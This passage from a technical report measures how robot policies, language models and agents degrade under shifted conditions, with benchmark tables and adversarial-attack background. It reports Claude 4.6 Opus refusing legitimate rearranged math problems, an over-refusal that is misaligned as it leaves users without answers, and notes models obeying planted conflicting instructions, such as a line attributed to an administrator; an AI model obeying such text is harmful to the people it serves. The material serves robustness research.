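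| Robot | Starting pose; calibration error | First grasp fails; object dropped; joints displaced |
| Language | Instruction reworded | Instruction restated |

The goal and the test for success stay the same in every altered task. The researchers ran each of the 1,648 altered tasks twice in each of six rounds of review, and corrected or removed invalid versions. These checks matter because a change that makes a task impossible would lower the success rate without showing any brittleness.

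All 17 policies did worse under the shifts. Their success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% under nominal conditions. Average success rates ranged from 33.9% to 71.2% under static shifts and from 35.3% to 81.8% under runtime shifts. The mean drop across the policies was about 32 percentage points for static shifts and 26.5 percentage points for runtime shifts.

Nominal scores poorly predicted how the policies would rank under static shifts. FastWAM, which learned to predict future video as well as movements, scored higher than π0.5 under nominal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but lower under static shifts (55.9% against 66.7%). In ImageNetV2, by contrast, the old test still ranked the classifiers well. π0 had the smallest static drop, 25.1 points, but only because it started at 63.8%. It lost 39% of its nominal score, while MolmoAct2 lost 27%, falling from 97.2% to 71.2%.

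### Mild and severe shifts

The averages combine changes that did no harm with changes that made a policy fail almost completely. The next table gives success rates for three policies, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Shift | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| New table texture | 94.2% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Instruction reworded | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97.1% |
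| Lighting changed during the task | 92.1% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Object moved before the start | 73.3% | 64.2% | 60.4% |
| Object moved during the task | 50.4% | 21.7% | 52.5% |
| Path restricted | 17.5% | 14.2% | 88.7% |
| Object dropped on the way | 66.2% | 30.8% | 1.3% |
| Camera position changed before the start | 0.0% | 38.3% | 6.3% |
| Fixed delay or different control rate | 0.8% | 4.2% | 86.7% |

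LingBot-VA had the best average under runtime shifts, but it almost never recovered a dropped object, while π0.5 did so about two times in three. Each of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of attempts or fewer under at least one of the 42 changes, so its worst-case performance was close to zero, whatever its average.

The change in timing caused the most widespread failures. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of attempts, and nine of those never succeeded. X-VLA still succeeded in 71.7% of attempts and LingBot-VA in 86.7%, so the tasks remained possible. A brief delay in the middle of the task did far less harm, and π0.5 still succeeded in 87.5% of attempts.

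*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for the collapse under the timing shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. It studies a single kind of delay, in which policies analyse the scene only occasionally and reuse the old analysis in between. The robot moves in the meantime, so the old analysis no longer matches the robot's position. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a policy trained with up-to-date analysis succeeded in 61.4% of attempts when it received a new analysis only every two seconds. A policy trained at the refresh rate it ran at reached 97.5%. When Yang and colleagues, who work for the carmaker Leapmotor, included outdated analysis in the training, success at the two-second rate rose to 95.5%. The timing shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers several changes, so outdated analysis may explain only part of that collapse.

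### Which camera moved

Changing the camera position reduced π0.5's score to 0.0% in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. But *ΔWAM* (2026), which compares policies on the older benchmark *LIBERO-Plus*, reports a score of 75.4% for π0.5 under changed camera views. In *Cross-View Action Consistency*, a version of π0.5 trained with one fixed camera scored 16.8% on the *LIBERO-Plus* camera tests.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which cameras each study altered. Many policies receive one picture from a camera that films the whole scene and another from a camera on the robot's wrist. *LIBERO-Plus* moves only the scene camera, so the wrist picture stays reliable. The cross-view researchers blanked out the wrist picture in both training and testing so the policy could not rely on it. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the affected cameras vary by task.

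Two versions of another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, support this explanation. Under changed camera views in *LIBERO-Plus*, the version with a wrist camera scored 59.7%, and the version without one scored 16.8%. When the camera position changed in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the order reversed, to 15.4% with the wrist camera and 65.0% without it. This would be expected if the newer test often disturbs the wrist camera. An extra sensor can make a policy more vulnerable to one change while protecting it against another. When something hid the object from the scene camera, the version with the wrist camera succeeded in 66.3% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the version without it.

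The same policy can score very differently on the same benchmark. *ΔWAM* lists π0 at 13.8% under changed camera views and at 61.0% in a rerun. Scores also vary between benchmarks. Without any shift, π0's success rate is 94.2% in *LIBERO-Plus* but 63.8% on the eight tasks of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. This 30-point difference is a good reason not to compare drops across benchmarks too closely.

### Repeating the old motion

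*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes simple tests, run before the benchmark was built, on a task in which a robot puts a can of soup in a basket. When the can was moved, the robot still reached for the place where it had usually stood in training. When the can was replaced or removed, the robot still made the original grasping motion. Replacing the instruction with meaningless text barely changed the motion.

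The researchers caution that these observations do not establish that the policies have memorised their movements. A policy might also make the familiar motion because it fails to notice the change, or because nothing in its training covers a missing object. The scores do rule out the simplest form of memorisation for at least some policies. If π0.5 could only replay old movements, it would hardly succeed in 73.3% of attempts when the object starts somewhere else.

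*LIBERO-Plus* reports more systematic tests of ten policies. For five of them, adding distracting objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target object lowered it a lot. This is consistent with a shortcut based on location, like the one used by the network that learned where stars and moons appeared instead of their shapes.

In another test, the researchers removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on one group of tasks, and did clearly worse only on tasks with several steps. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The scene alone had apparently been enough to identify the task during training.

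The small drops for reworded instructions do not show that a policy understands language, because a policy that ignores its instructions will be perfectly robust to rewording. Testing for understanding also requires cases in which a change of wording should change the action. Failing such a case reveals a weakness that tests with reworded instructions alone would miss, though it is not brittleness as defined here, because the correct action has changed.

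### Changes during the task and in combination

Testing a change made before a task starts doesn't predict the result of a similar change during the task. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the destination started in a new place, but 29.2% when it moved partway through. It succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the camera changed before the start, but 60.8% when it changed during the task. The changes before and during the task may have differed in size, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of timing.

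*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested whether up-to-date camera images help a policy cope with a change by freezing the images just before the disturbance, for an eighth of the length of a normal attempt. When an object moved, π0.5 scored 50.4% with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, live images made the results worse. π0.5 scored 21.1% with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones, and Cosmos Policy scored 9.0% and 50.0%. Seeing the obstacle seems to have disrupted these policies more than the obstacle itself did. Making the policies update their plans more often didn't consistently improve results either.

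Some shifts that do little harm separately do a lot of harm together. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts with a tighter fit between object and container, and in 92.5% with a recoloured object. With both changes, it succeeded in 12.5% of attempts, compared with the roughly 65% expected if the two effects were independent.

That result should be read with some caution. All five policies tested on this combination scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, although their scores differ widely elsewhere. Succeeding at one task in eight would give 12.5%, so perhaps one task stayed easy and the other seven became nearly impossible for any policy. The six rounds of review covered the single shifts, so the combined scenes may contain faults that those rounds could not catch.

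The same pattern does not explain every combination. When the object dropped and the instruction was restated, π0.5 succeeded in 17.5% of attempts, while the four other policies succeeded in between 0% and 2.9%. Restating the instruction alone had no effect on π0.5. Other combinations had mild effects. With a resized object on a new table texture, all five policies succeeded in 73.8% to 82.5% of attempts. A tester can't tell from the results for single shifts which pairs are dangerous, and 42 shifts make 861 pairs to test.

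### Training on known shifts

Developers often respond to a drop in performance by training on the changed conditions, which can work very well for changes of camera position. In *Cross-View Action Consistency*, the success rate of the version of π0.5 trained with one fixed camera fell from 91.1% under nominal conditions to 16.8% when the scene camera changed. The researchers rendered 338,575 pairs of pictures, each pair showing the same moment from the usual camera and from a different one. Ordinary training on these pairs raised the success rate under changed cameras to 79.8%. Adding a penalty when the policy's planned movements differed between the two pictures raised it to 87.2%, with no loss under nominal conditions.

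The penalty worked only when the paired pictures showed the same moment. When the researchers applied it to pictures of different moments, the policy learned to make similar movements in situations that called for different ones, and its success rate under changed cameras was only 25.8%.

The 87.2% applies to new attempts, but the training and test views came from the same range of camera positions. In a harder test of such training, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on data from *LIBERO-Plus* and the other on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Under the new static shifts, the first fell from 92.1% to 59.2% and the second from 92.5% to 59.3%. Under runtime shifts, they scored 63.8% and 64.3% respectively.

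There was no gain even on the kinds of change that the two benchmarks share. A general lack of improvement might otherwise have been unsurprising, because the new benchmark adds many changes, such as delays and restricted paths.

| Static shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Without *LIBERO-Plus* training | With *LIBERO-Plus* training |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| Noise or blur | 95.4% | 91.7% |
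| Robot's starting pose | 57.5% | 57.9% |
| Instruction reworded | 92.1% | 90.0% |

These figures are means over the four groups of tasks, and differences of a few points may be chance. The comparison also covers only one pair of policies, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not report how well the extra training worked on the original *LIBERO-Plus* shifts. Still, a buyer who read that a policy was "trained for robustness to camera position" would expect more than 9.6%.

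The two results are compatible because training in the cross-view study densely covered the range of test conditions, while the OpenVLA-OFT version was tested on camera shifts that someone else had defined. Robustness seems to depend on how closely the training conditions cover the new ones, which a shared label such as "camera position" does not guarantee.

The cross-view study tested cases between these by leaving parts of the range out of training. Its penalty improved on ordinary training for views beyond the trained range of sideways angles, distances and camera rotations, but height was an exception. After training with a camera raised by 8 degrees, the policy with the penalty did worse at 15 degrees than the policy without it. On a real robot, ordinary training with three cameras gave 80 successes in 90 attempts from the trained positions and 48 in 90 from new ones. With the penalty,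 the figures were 79 and 67, which reduced the gap between trained and new positions from 32 successes to 12.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests whether training under changed conditions on some tasks helps with changed conditions on others. π0.5 was trained on 800 demonstrations under changed conditions and 800 ordinary ones, then tested on tasks whose changed versions it had not practised. It had practised these tasks under normal conditions, because the ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks. Average success over five kinds of shift rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The other four kinds improved by 8.7 points on average, and success under camera changes reached only 20.8%.

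Other developers try to make policies more robust without showing them the shifts in advance. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a component to OpenVLA-OFT that weakens the parts of a picture that seem irrelevant to the instruction. Success on *LIBERO-Plus* rose modestly, from 69.6% to 72.6%, with gains for all seven kinds of change. The two policies that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* classes as robustness-oriented, Anchor-Align and RIPT-VLA, dropped by 35.4 and 33.1 points under static shifts, slightly more than the average policy.

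A developer who knows what will change in deployment can therefore often repair most of the damage, given enough suitable data. The evidence supports much less confidence about repairing damage from changes that nobody anticipated, and an opponent has good reason to look for such changes.

### How far the robot results reach

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulation. Simulated pictures lack some of the variety of real ones, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary mass or friction. When an object "drops", the simulator places it within the robot's reach. The real-robot tests are much smaller, with three tasks in the cross-view study, but performance also fell sharply in them and in the camera trials by Li and colleagues.

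With only eight test tasks, a single awkward task can move an average by several points. The tasks are also not necessarily new to the policies, since the original training of the published versions may have included them.

The researchers' choice of shifts also affects the ranking. Eight of the 22 static shifts concern objects and layout, while one concerns timing. If each shift counts equally, MolmoAct2 leads LingBot-VA by 71.2% to 68.7%. If each of the six categories counts equally, LingBot-VA leads by 76.0% to 65.6%, mainly because MolmoAct2 never succeeded under the timing shift. A warehouse with an unreliable network and fixed shelves would need a different weighting, which could only come from measurements taken there.

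## Controlled experiments on language models and agents

In the robot tests, rewording an instruction did little harm, partly because some policies barely used the instruction. A language model answering a written question, however, has only the text to work from. The prompt's wording, layout and surrounding text make up much of the model's deployment context, and researchers can change each of them without changing the question or its answer.

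Sclar and colleagues (2024) developed FormatSpread, which varies only superficial formatting such as separators, capital letters and spacing (Sadrieh, 2026, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, with the largest gap in LLaMA-2-13B.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added one irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems. For example, a problem about counting apples might mention that five of them are small. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), a single clause of this kind cut accuracy by up to 65%, with the largest loss in Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

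Both figures are maxima, and both come from small models that are now old. At the time, making models larger was not enough to solve the problem. Sadrieh cites a comparison of Llama-2 chat models in which the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Drops that come from the scoring

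A model's score can fall because its answers get worse or because the scoring program misreads correct ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly under each of two prompts, and the scoring program looks for a lone letter. The first prompt asks for a single letter, and the program counts all 90 correct answers. The second prompt asks which option is correct, and in 60 of its 90 correct replies the model writes something like "photosynthesis, the second option". The program finds no letter in those 60 replies, so the score falls from 90 to 30.

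Log-likelihood scoring can go wrong in another way. The program compares the probabilities the model gives A, B, C and D as the next token and records the most probable letter, without reading a reply. Suppose that under a new wording the model would reply "The answer is B", which is correct. Its most probable next token is then "The", at perhaps 97%. If A has 0.8% and B has 0.6%, the program records A and marks the question wrong.

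Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring problems like these explain much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates for each. Where they could, they scored the results with both the older methods and an LLM judge. The judge is a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply matches the correct answer in meaning.

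On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the LLM judge.

The judge also made the ranking of four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order is always the same, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

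Two checks support their argument. On a set of mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as steady as the judge's, so a scoring program can work well if it isn't too rigid. People who read a sample of the replies also mostly agreed with the judge. Their agreement matters because the main judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was one of the seven models under test.

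The evidence for stability is convincing for average scores, but less so for individual answers. The human readers checked 300 questions, each with answers from all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong, while for the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it depended on the template for 48% of questions. Random sampling is an unlikely explanation because the models always chose the most probable next token, though mistakes by the readers may account for a few cases. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but the figures also show that individual answers can change often while the average hardly moves.

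Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four models from two families. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, so a template that helped with one example could hurt with another. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by finding one best template.

Hua and colleagues did not repeat the FormatSpread tests on LLaMA-2-13B, so their work doesn't settle how much of the 76-point gap was real. Whether a misread answer counts as a failure also depends on who or what reads it in use. A person will accept "the second option", but a program that expects a letter will fail on it, just as in the test.

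### Rearranged problems and conflicting instructions

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much harsher changes. They rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the words, mix the letters of two problems, or lay the text out in a grid. If a model needed a rule to recover the original problem, the prompt included it.

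The strongest models lost little performance, with average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models lost up to 54% on average, and some scored zero on particular versions.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it resembled an attempt to bypass them. A refusal is still a failure for a user who needs the answer, but at least the user can see it. Because of the refusals, the 52% loss is a poor measure of how well Claude can solve the rearranged problems.

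The results for open-weight models also need careful reading, because the researchers capped each answer at about 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that reached the cap as wrong. When the problem was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer and solved none of the problems. A higher cap might have led to some correct answers, though a model that writes at such length is not much use in practice.

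Many of the rewritten problems also require extra work. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked through the grid row by row and 65% when it snaked column by column. The mathematics was the same, but the second layout splits up the tokens that language models normally process, so the drop partly measures skill at decoding. All the models did relatively well when the researchers only substituted or added words, which is closer to the small changes this report covers.

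To remove the decoding problem, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve others first. The commercial models were less affected. In the open-weight models whose internals the researchers examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. This is consistent with distraction, but doesn't prove that the misplaced attention caused the errors.

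Golsefid tested more ordinary changes and increased their severity in steps. She expanded the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* into 4,473 tests and ran them on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. For each kind of change, she recorded a model's "collapse point", the lowest severity level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its starting score. For a model that starts at 95%, that means accuracy below 76%.

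The stronger models performed well despite rewording, typing errors and new formatting. Some changes to the surrounding text made GPT-4o-mini's performance collapse but caused no trouble for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Performance collapsed for all four models when the prompt included conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint to use the wrong operation to a line attributed to an administrator.

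This last weakness is harder to classify. If a user asks a question and then adds "ignore that", the user may have changed the task, and the model would then be right to obey. Obeying is more clearly a failure when the instruction comes from somebody with no authority over the model, such as an opponent who plants text where an agent will read it.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, made from random letters, before each question, so that the added text contained no information relevant to the answer. They compared each of eight models' answers with and without this text on four sets of questions.

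Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without the extra text, and sᵢⱼ the probability when text j comes before it. With M different texts, the change for that question is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₘ) / M − sᵢ₀, where m = M.

Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

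Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lose the most. The next table shows both measures for ten made-up questions.

| Question | Correct without extra text | Correct with extra text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 4 to 10, each | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Average | 74% | 74% | 0 |

Average accuracy doesn't change, because the gains on questions 2 and 3 cancel the loss on question 1. Instability is (50 + 40 + 10) / 10 = 10 points. The worst tenth is question 1 alone, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

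Gains and losses also cancelled out in the real results. Across the four sets of questions, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but its worst-affected tenth lost up to 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's worst-affected tenth lost up to 53.2 points. Both maximum losses occurred on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model, on GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy without extra text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
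|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Adding meaningless text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy by 8.5 points, but accuracy in its worst tail still fell by 21.5 points.

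### How much of the tail is chance

Chance alone would produce some instability, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question without extra text and 20 with it. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right in both conditions, the difference between the two measured rates still has a standard deviation of

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) = 0.158,

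or about 16 points. Selecting the tenth of questions with the largest losses also selects those with the worst luck.

The researchers estimated this effect by drawing both groups from the answers without extra text, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the measured value. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, the measured loss in the worst tail was 28.9 points, of which an estimated 16.8 were due to chance. For Mistral Large 3, the figures were 65.3 and 12.1. The results in the table above include this correction.

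They also used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that chance errors in the first half could not inflate the result. The measured loss was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3. The loss is therefore real for both models, but its size is uncertain because the worst tenth of this set is only 19 questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 6.9 to 24.4 points.

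### Which questions change

The worst-affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. Any two models' lists of the 50 worst-affected questions shared about eight on average, compared with about five expected by chance. Random noise can't explain this, because each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable. When the researchers split a model's answers in half, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average.

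These results suggest that a substitute model would be little help in predicting which questions a target model will miss when random text is added, although adversarial images made on a substitute often fool the target too. The opponent would have to query the target itself. A second model might help a defender, since it is unlikely to miss the same questions and could catch some of the errors.

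It is hard to predict which questions will be affected, even for a single model. Zhang and colleagues found no link between how ambiguous a question was and whether it was affected. Results tended to change more on questions where the model was already unsure, but this link was modest and didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Similarly, the first-order analysis in the theory section allows for large changes but doesn't predict where they will occur.

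Ordinary text, such as random web pages and earlier questions from the same test, made GPT-5.4's answers unstable much as the pseudo-words did. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect, but mostly on different questions from the ones that changed after 10,000. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two sets of changes was only 0.08. Testing a model with a short piece of irrelevant text therefore shows little about which questions a long one will affect.

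Most of these tests turned off the models' reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers, and the rest used the lowest setting available. Turning on even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced the instability of GPT-5.4. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. More reasoning did not always help further, and large losses remained on some questions. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 made few new calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The largest figures therefore apply best to answers produced with little or no reasoning, which many products rely on.

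Training a model to be more capable doesn't necessarily make it steadier. On the older MMLU exam questions, the base version of Gemma-4-12B scored 58.5% and the version trained to follow instructions scored 78.5%, but worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose less, from 13.7 to 21.3 points.

### Why unsteady answers matter more for agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their output. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools and memory. An agent's context soon fills with web pages, logs and old tool results, much of it irrelevant to the next step.

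A single bad step can make the whole task fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and it can't recover from a mistake. If errors are independent, it finishes the task 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. If irrelevant text lowers its accuracy on one step from 98% to 48%, the average accuracy per step falls by only 2.5 points, but the agent finishes just 33% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, so this example overstates the damage. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how the instability they found adds up over many steps.

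### Renamed and regrouped tools

A harness gives an agent a name and a description for each tool. Faghih and colleagues (2025), cited in Ye's *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), found that editing descriptions alone can change which of two tools a model chooses, even when the tools take identical inputs.

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when their tools do the same things but have to be called differently. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. To move to a drawer, an agent originally wrote `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. In a mild change, the researchers renamed the tools and their inputs, so the command became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. In a stronger change, they also merged the 13 tools into five, and the command became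 `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools each time.

The researchers had trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with the original tools under three different harnesses. The plainest gave a one-line description of each tool. The middle harness also listed the tools that would work at each step. The most detailed added fuller descriptions and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

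With one of the two training methods, the success rate of the agent with the most detailed harness fell 17.3 points after the stronger change to the tools, from 86.9% to 69.6%. The drop was 45.2 points with the middle harness and 47.8 with the plainest. The agent with the plainest harness had handled the mild renaming, so testing only that change would have missed the problem.

With the plainest harness, 81.2% of the agent's commands after the stronger change had an invalid format. It wrote commands such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which resemble the old tool's commands but match neither version. An LLM judge that looked only at meaning might accept that command, but the software rejected it, so strict matching measures a real failure here.

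Training sometimes made the model perform worse. With the other training method and the plainest harness, the agent succeeded in 2.7% of tasks after the stronger change, while the same model without that training succeeded in 13.5%. The trained model had apparently learned the old commands so firmly that it could no longer follow the new descriptions.

The same general pattern appeared in a simulated online shop, where the success rate of an agent with a plain harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5%. But Kim and colleagues tested changed tools only on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, after training them for one narrow kind of task. Larger general-purpose models may adapt much better to new tool names.

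### Tools that stop working

Ye studied larger models using tools that looked the same throughout, though some stopped working. Each agent had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed at fixed points without notice. A failed call returned a failure message, so an agent that used this message could discover the change by trying another group.

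The next table shows how often agents completed the job after the second change point, compared with runs in which the same group of tools worked throughout. A turn counted as complete even if the agent tried some broken tools first, as long as it used a working one and any supporting tools it needed.

| Model | No change | An earlier group works again | A group that never worked before now works |
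|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

When the new group of tools started to work, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never called it in 57% of turns. GPT-5.5 did better because it kept calling tools from several groups, so it depended less on any one group. But it also made many unnecessary calls, which can be slow and expensive.

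Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. This simple instruction helped the two more capable models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then always included the working group in their calls when it was new. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still often left it out. A developer who tests this remedy only on a strong model could wrongly assume it would also protect a less capable one.

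Ye's tools were simulated, and each model had only 16 runs in this test. Broken tools also reported that they had failed. The experiment didn't cover tools that return plausible but false results, which would probably be harder to detect. An ordinary outage or an opponent who can disable a service can cause the kind of change that Ye tested.

### The harness as part of the system

Changing the harness can alter results even when the tools stay the same. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini tasks that involved finding two objects and putting them away. Without any extra training, it succeeded in 17.1% of them with the plainest harness and 61.0% with the most detailed one. The gap shows that a score depends on the harness as well as the model, so a buyer who plans to run a model with different software would need to measure its performance in that set-up. It doesn't show that GPT-5 Mini is brittle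 in the sense used here, because the detailed harness gave the agent extra information, taken directly from the simulator, about which tools would work at each step.

Adding helpful information to a harness after training is itself a distribution shift, and the model doesn't always get the full benefit. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the plainest harness and tested it with the most detailed one. Its success rate was up to 22.5 points lower than when they used the detailed harness for both training and testing.

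## Experiments in which an opponent chooses the change

A benchmark such as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests every model on the same list of changes. An opponent instead tries changes on a single model until one causes a failure, then reuses it.

### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose an opponent can try 200 harmless-looking conditions, and each one independently has a 1% chance of breaking the model. The chance that at least one of them does is

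1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If conditions come up at random in ordinary use and about 1% of them break the model, it fails about 1% of the time. A tester who tries only ten conditions has about a 10% chance of finding a failure. An opponent needs to find only one condition that breaks the model, because the model fails every time the opponent recreates that condition.

A model often fails under several real conditions for the same reason, so its failures are not independent. If dim light breaks it, slightly dimmer light probably will too. Suppose the 200 conditions form ten groups of 20, and all the conditions in a group either break the model or don't. The chance of at least one failure is then only 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%, although the expected number of failing conditions is still two. The figure of 87% can therefore be far too high. But the opponent now needs only ten tries to cover all the conditions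 instead of 200, and any success comes with 19 others, so the opponent doesn't have to reproduce the exact lighting that worked.

The calculation also assumes that the opponent has no information to guide the search. If the model outputs a confidence score, the opponent can keep each change that lowers the score and build on it, even if that change causes no error by itself. An opponent who has the model's weights can search even more efficiently, using the linear argument to compute a harmful combination of pixel changes in one step.

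### What the opponent knows and controls

An opponent may have a model's weights or may only be able to send it queries. Some opponents can change only the physical scene, so they can put a sticker on a sign but can't edit the camera's image. This can be true even of an opponent who has the weights.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, measured how well attacks work when an opponent has to design them on a substitute model, and how much extra knowledge of the target helps. The target was a small network that sorted CIFAR photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy. In every case, the attacker used Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method and could alter all the pixels. The accuracies under attack below are calculated from the reported drops.

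| What the attacker has | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10% accuracy, so even the least informed attacker lowered the network's accuracy most of the way to chance. The researchers suspected that CIFAR made the attack easy, because its pictures are so alike that a substitute model turns out much like the target. But blurring the attacker's training pictures raised the network's accuracy only from 18% to 20%.

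They also tested a defence in which the owner keeps spare models in case an opponent steals the one in use. Splitting the training data among three models left each one weaker, with 10% to 12% accuracy under the least informed attack. Keeping the model secret gave little protection in these tests, but all five attackers could edit the image file, which an opponent outside the computer system usually can't do.

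### Altered road signs

The first attacks on deep networks also changed image files. In 2013, according to Communications of the ACM, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google altered a picture of a school bus by adding a pattern too faint to see, and the classifier confidently labelled it an ostrich. At first it was unclear whether such attacks could affect a real vision system, which receives its images from a camera. In 2018, students at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from various directions.

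In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered road signs to fool an image classifier. An attacker has to choose the alteration before the car arrives, and it has to work from many distances and angles. The researchers therefore searched for one pattern that fooled the classifier on average across many views of the sign, some photographed and some simulated. They had full knowledge of the classifier but changed only the surface of the sign.

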